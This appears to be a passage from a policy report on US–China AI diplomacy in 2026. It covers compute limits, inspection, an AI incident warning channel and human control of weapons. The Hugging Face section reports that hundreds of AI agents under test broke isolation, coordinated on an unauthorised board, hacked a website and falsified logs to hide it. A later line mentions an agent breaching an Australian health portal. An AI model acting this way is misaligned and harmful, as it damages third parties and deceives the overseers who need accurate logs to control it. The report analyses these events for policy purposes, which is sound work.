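Kokotajlo argues that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the large, open projects. That is probably right under Plan A, where the open projects continue to improve. Under a moratorium, the open projects would stop improving, so even a slow secret project would eventually pass them. A stricter agreement would therefore need to be better at detecting secret projects.

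A country might also break the agreement openly by expelling the inspectors. With a million H100s working together, it could then perform 10²⁶ operations, 100 times the MIRI limit, in under three days. To reduce this danger, Plan A would have both countries destroy the data centres they built after the deal if the deal collapses. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling existing chips, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it so that people could keep using today's AI.

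Algorithmic progress weakens any fixed limit on computing power. Scher and colleagues use a rate at which algorithmic efficiency triples every year. If that continues, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and a rule about groups of 16 chips would have to cover single chips within three years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself.

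The MIRI draft restricts research as well as compute because, without a ban on research, governments would have to keep lowering the compute limit, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so governments could track them through interviews and intelligence. Tracking them would become much less useful if AI agents did the research, because a small group with enough chips could then do the work of thousands.

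### Inspection as espionage

Inspectors might steal the methods they were sent to check, and a monitoring device on a data centre's network could secretly send information to the other country. American laboratories have more to lose because they are ahead. Chinese officials also have reason to be cautious, because a full count of chips and data centres would give American planners a list of targets.

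The neutral data centre is meant to solve this problem, and the idea has some support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues that cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Someone would still have to choose the centre's location and make sure that neither side had tampered with it. Armies would be the most reluctant to take part. Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could check before an army moved them to a secret location.

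Plan A would instead have the companies publish their research, which would leave less to steal. But American companies would then come close to giving away their lead.

### Unequal starting positions

Even with better inspections, the two countries would have to agree on how much compute each could keep. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to Chan. A ceiling at China's present level of compute would require the United States to give up about 80 per cent of its own, on Kahl's figures. If both countries instead cut their compute in half, the United States would keep its five-to-one advantage, and China would be agreeing to stay behind.

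Friedman objects to Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract Beijing but are the terms Washington is least likely to accept. Friedman also argues that a deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports no clear consensus on how far working verification tools would change governments' decisions.

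The United States could also offer China chips in exchange for verification. Baker and colleagues point out that if the United States could verify how Chinese companies used exported chips, it might not need to ban the exports. China would get better chips, American companies would get the revenue, and Washington would learn more about Chinese AI than it does now. But this works only if Beijing still wants the chips. Its reluctance to buy the H200 suggests that the offer is already losing value, and it will lose more as Huawei's chips improve.

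## Talks, warning channels and human control of weapons

Since 2023, the United States and China have discussed a channel for warning each other about AI accidents and a promise to keep humans in control of weapons. Both measures are much smaller than a compute limit with inspectors, and the two governments have negotiated nothing close to that. Much of what people believe about these talks comes from officials' remarks, which often go beyond what is in the documents.

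### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

President Biden and Xi held the first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two countries needed an emergency line for AI. In its summary, the White House mentioned only a need for government talks on the risks of advanced AI.

Those talks began in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. The two governments issued separate summaries and no joint document.

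Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks the Chinese naturally suspect a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. The American chip controls gave them some reason to be suspicious. Sullivan also thinks the Chinese found the risk of losing control of AI too abstract, because they were more interested in applying AI than in reaching AGI. The timing was also poor, with an American presidential election only months away.

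In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written summaries, so it is the firmest commitment in the record, although it isn't a treaty and nobody checks compliance. Later descriptions of the agreement are often broader. The Los Angeles Times, for example, calls it an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The written version would let AI analyse radar data, judge whether an attack was real and recommend a response, as long as a person made the final decision.

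Sullivan called the agreement "a breaking of the seal." He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but he says they didn't seem particularly interested.

### The return to talks in May 2026

The Trump administration changed its mind after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company held it back from general release. Before Trump's state visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, officials quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel. One senior American official said the channel's form and level of formality were "yet to be determined".

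The visit seems to have produced no written commitment on AI. The summary of the White House fact sheet in Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement* lists trade and investment boards, rare earths, aircraft, beef and North Korea, but not AI. Fudan University (2026) still credited the meeting with helping to bring AI into a more pragmatic dialogue between the two countries.

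Few policymakers in Washington wanted anything more ambitious. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said at the time that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a winner-take-all race.

### Two accounts of the September summit

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York the weekend before Xi came to Washington in September. Their teams discussed AI alongside trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported that the officials talked about sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called this the two countries' first AI dialogue, but they had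 already held AI talks in Geneva.

After the summit, each government published its own account. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list. China's State Council used the same wording on AI as Xinhua, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

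| | White House fact sheet | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| **Next meeting** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Warning channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| **Terminology** | Both countries agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such item |
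| **Nuclear arms control** | Trump called for talks with Russia and China | No such item |

The two texts agree on the substance about AI but differ on whether China accepted Trump's new name for it. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term, but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The term could cause confusion, because a Chinese official who took "SI incident" in the researchers' sense would conclude that none had ever happened.

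According to the Chinese account, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. Neither account included a definition of an AI incident or a deadline for reporting one.

### Shenzhen, "joint guardrails" and Miami

Bessent raised expectations before the next summit. On 10 November he said the two countries would share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The US government tightened its chip controls on 16 November, and Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November.

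The main AI result came from a television interview on 20 November, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Xi's general call to keep AI under human control, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes from Xinhua, is consistent with Bessent's claim but doesn't confirm it. The Lima agreement is therefore better documented, though the agreement Bessent described would cover far more weapons.

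On the same day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, because super intelligence "may be too super". He had previously argued that regulation would help China to win. He gave no details of the guardrails or of when the two governments would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He told a Fox News reporter that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value, as Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*. Almost any policy could fit that description, and the guardrails are so far only an intention to negotiate.

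Trump also met Xi and Vladimir Putin together for the first time. They agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to WGCU.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December 2026, which would be Trump and Xi's fourth meeting of the year. On 5 December Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026) reported that Trump had announced Xi would attend. Trump doesn't expect Putin to come, according to Sputnik Türkiye's *Trump* (2026), so another three-way meeting there looks unlikely.

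### What human involvement would mean

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in two ways that would have very different effects. Under the first, humans must take part in "any" military decision that AI makes. That would cover a single drone choosing a target, and even the guns that navies have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, which can fire without a person approving each shot. Under the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general could then approve an attack and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets.

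The narrower version is easier to reconcile with American plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command and is probably closer to what the two presidents meant. Udinmwen points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

A human can take part in a decision to attack without having much control over it. An officer might have to approve each strike, or might only be able to stop a system that is already attacking. If a machine proposes 100 targets and an officer has ten minutes to check them, that leaves six seconds per target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He said nobody has worked out enough concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. Without such scenarios, negotiators can't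 easily tell which decisions most need a human.

Keeping a human in charge is a much smaller military disadvantage in nuclear war than in conventional war. A country with missile submarines can wait for better information because it will still be able to retaliate the next day, while a ship under attack near Taiwan may have less than a minute to respond. Since both militaries want AI partly for its speed, each would be tempted to remove the human from battlefield decisions, and the other would have hardly any way to check whether it had.

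National laws could make the promise firmer without a treaty. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability as the American military adopts AI, but neither has passed, according to Frudd. If Congress passed them, Chinese planners could read the laws but would still have to guess whether American commanders would follow them in a war.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test case

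An incident channel lets one government tell the other about a dangerous AI accident before the other mistakes it for an attack. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face shows how difficult that could be.

On 11 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability began to break into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. According to a Reuters report cited by VOA, nearly 700 of them penetrated Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide their actions. The attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

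Both companies are American, so Washington had no obvious reason to call Beijing. But if the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, Chinese investigators would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders operating from American computers and covering their tracks, which is what they would expect from an American military operation. OpenAI didn't know the truth for a week after the attack, so American officials could not have learned it from the company during that time.

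The governments haven't said which incidents would justify using the channel, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Specialists who spoke to VOA suggested criteria that could lead to different decisions about the Hugging Face case. Paul Triolo expects a notice whenever an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to internet resources in either country, which would probably cover the intrusion. Kyle Chan expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital, so the intrusion might not qualify. Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, but on 16 July nobody outside OpenAI could have told which of these the intrusion was.

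A warning would normally have to pass from a company to its own government and then to the other government. Triolo thinks each country first needs rules that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing rules differ widely. A 2025 California law gives large developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to a state office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Chinese cybersecurity rules from the same year give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious incident.

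Triolo also wants dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the two countries' existing AI safety institutions. For now the channel seems to be an open line between Bessent and He Lifeng, according to *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026). Both are economic officials, and the channel could lapse if either leaves office, just as the talks that Sullivan began lapsed when the administration changed.

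When a reporting deadline starts matters more than how long it is. Suppose a company has 24 hours to report an incident after discovering it, and its government has another 24 hours to warn the other country. If the deadline had started when OpenAI identified its agents, Beijing would have heard on 22 July, nine days after the attack ended. If it had started with Hugging Face's disclosure, Beijing would have heard by 18 July, but could not have been told who was responsible. An early warning would have to be incomplete and corrected later. A government under attack should also be able to use the channel to ask whether the other knows anything about it.

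After a warning, the receiving government would want to know whether the agents were still running, what they had reached and how to keep them out. The American government might not want to answer, because a full account of the intrusion could reveal unrepaired software flaws and the abilities of an unreleased model. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well both sides protect such information. The governments have not said whether the country responsible must shut its system down or let the other side examine the evidence, which would be less convincing if logs had been falsified.

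### When a warning would be believed

A government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to claim it was an accident. In an example with invented numbers, Beijing detects an attack from American computers and puts the chance that Washington ordered it at 20 per cent. It expects Washington to report a real accident nine times out of ten, and to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident half the time. A warning would then lower the chance that the attack was deliberate to about 12 per cent, and the absence of one would raise it to about 56 per cent.

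A slow warning channel might be worse than none, because once a channel exists, the other side expects to hear something and finds silence more alarming. If OpenAI had taken nine days to recognise its own agents after an attack on China, Beijing could have read the delay as a sign of guilt.

A warning channel also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese leaders sometimes withhold contact to show displeasure, so a channel would be most useful if technical staff could keep using it when their leaders weren't speaking.

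Yang doubts that a hotline between two capitals is the right model. Only a few states have nuclear weapons, and they keep them in known places under a chain of command, but AI models spread across borders and anyone can run the open-weight ones. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models, Chinese models grew from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. If someone in Brazil used one of them to attack an American bank, the Chinese government might know no more about it than the US government.

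AI incidents can also harm third countries, and a US–China warning channel would not alert them. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health data portals, according to VOA.

Yang prefers to treat AI risk like a disease. An outbreak can start anywhere, so health authorities rely on reports from many hospitals and laboratories. International health rules require a government to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging an outbreak serious enough to report. But many people criticised China for sharing information about Covid too slowly, so wider reporting doesn't remove the temptation to hide bad news.

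### A common vocabulary and levels of response

The two countries need to agree on terms for AI risks and on how serious each risk is. Otherwise, the United States might send a routine notice that China treats as an emergency, or the reverse.

Chinese researchers have already developed one possible scale. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, proposed sorting models into green, yellow and red zones based on test results. Developers could release green models normally, would need stronger safeguards and tighter release controls for yellow ones, and would suspend the development or release of red ones. The scale grades models rather than accidents, so the governments would have to adapt it for an incident channel.

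The specialists' suggestions to VOA also form a scale. The examples in the table are theirs, but the participants listed for the lower three levels are illustrative.

| Level | Example | Who would talk |
|---|---|---|
| **Routine** | Recent incidents, safety practices and views of AI risk | Technical staff, at regular meetings |
| **Notice** | An agent breaks into a network in either country | Technical staff, through the channel |
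| **Serious harm** | An accidental attack shuts down a hospital | Ministers |
| **Emergency** | An incident affects nuclear command or similarly critical systems | The two countries' leaders |

The Hugging Face intrusion would have started at the second level. With such a scale, officials could send a notice without implying a crisis, so they would have less reason to wait until they were certain. Neither government has adopted one, but China's foreign ministry said after the September summit that all parties could "seek consensus" on terminology as the technology developed.

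### What these measures would change

A warning channel makes it less likely that an accident or a false alarm will start a war. Human control of nuclear weapons also reduces this risk, because a person may doubt an alarm that a machine would act on. Both measures are worth having even if the two countries never agree on anything else.

These measures do little for arms race stability. Being able to call the other government won't lead either one to train a smaller model or cancel a drone. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that the understanding on military decisions had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories had to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times. A battlefield rule could reduce the pressure to automate if each side were confident that the other was following it, but that confidence would be hard to establish.

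Supporters of small measures reply that larger ones need the same habits and institutions. To run an incident channel, each government must hire people who understand accident reports, require its companies to file them, and agree with the other government on what the terms mean. Inspectors checking a limit on compute would need all of that too. Sisson told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University, calls a conversation about risk the "low-hanging fruit". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the present relationship allows, so the practical alternative may be no agreement.

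The Cold War offers some support for this reply. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed on their first limits on strategic arms in 1972. The two countries got better at avoiding an accidental war, but they also kept building weapons. The Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986.

The American and Chinese record is too short to settle the matter. The Lima agreement came only six months after the failure in Geneva, which suggests that a bad first meeting can still lead to an agreement. But contact then lapsed until alarm about Mythos revived it in 2026. If shocks matter more than the habit of talking, a working channel may be valuable because officials can use it to raise a larger proposal when the next shock comes.

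Small measures can also have drawbacks. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts China's claims that it isn't interested in AGI. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing stresses how far behind it is and obtains easier terms. Washington later regretted the terms on which China joined the World Trade Organization, as well as an Obama-era agreement on hacking. This history is a good reason to be careful with "joint guardrails", which might limit the leader more than the follower. The concern applies much less to an incident channel, because either country can tell the other that something has gone wrong without giving up any capability.
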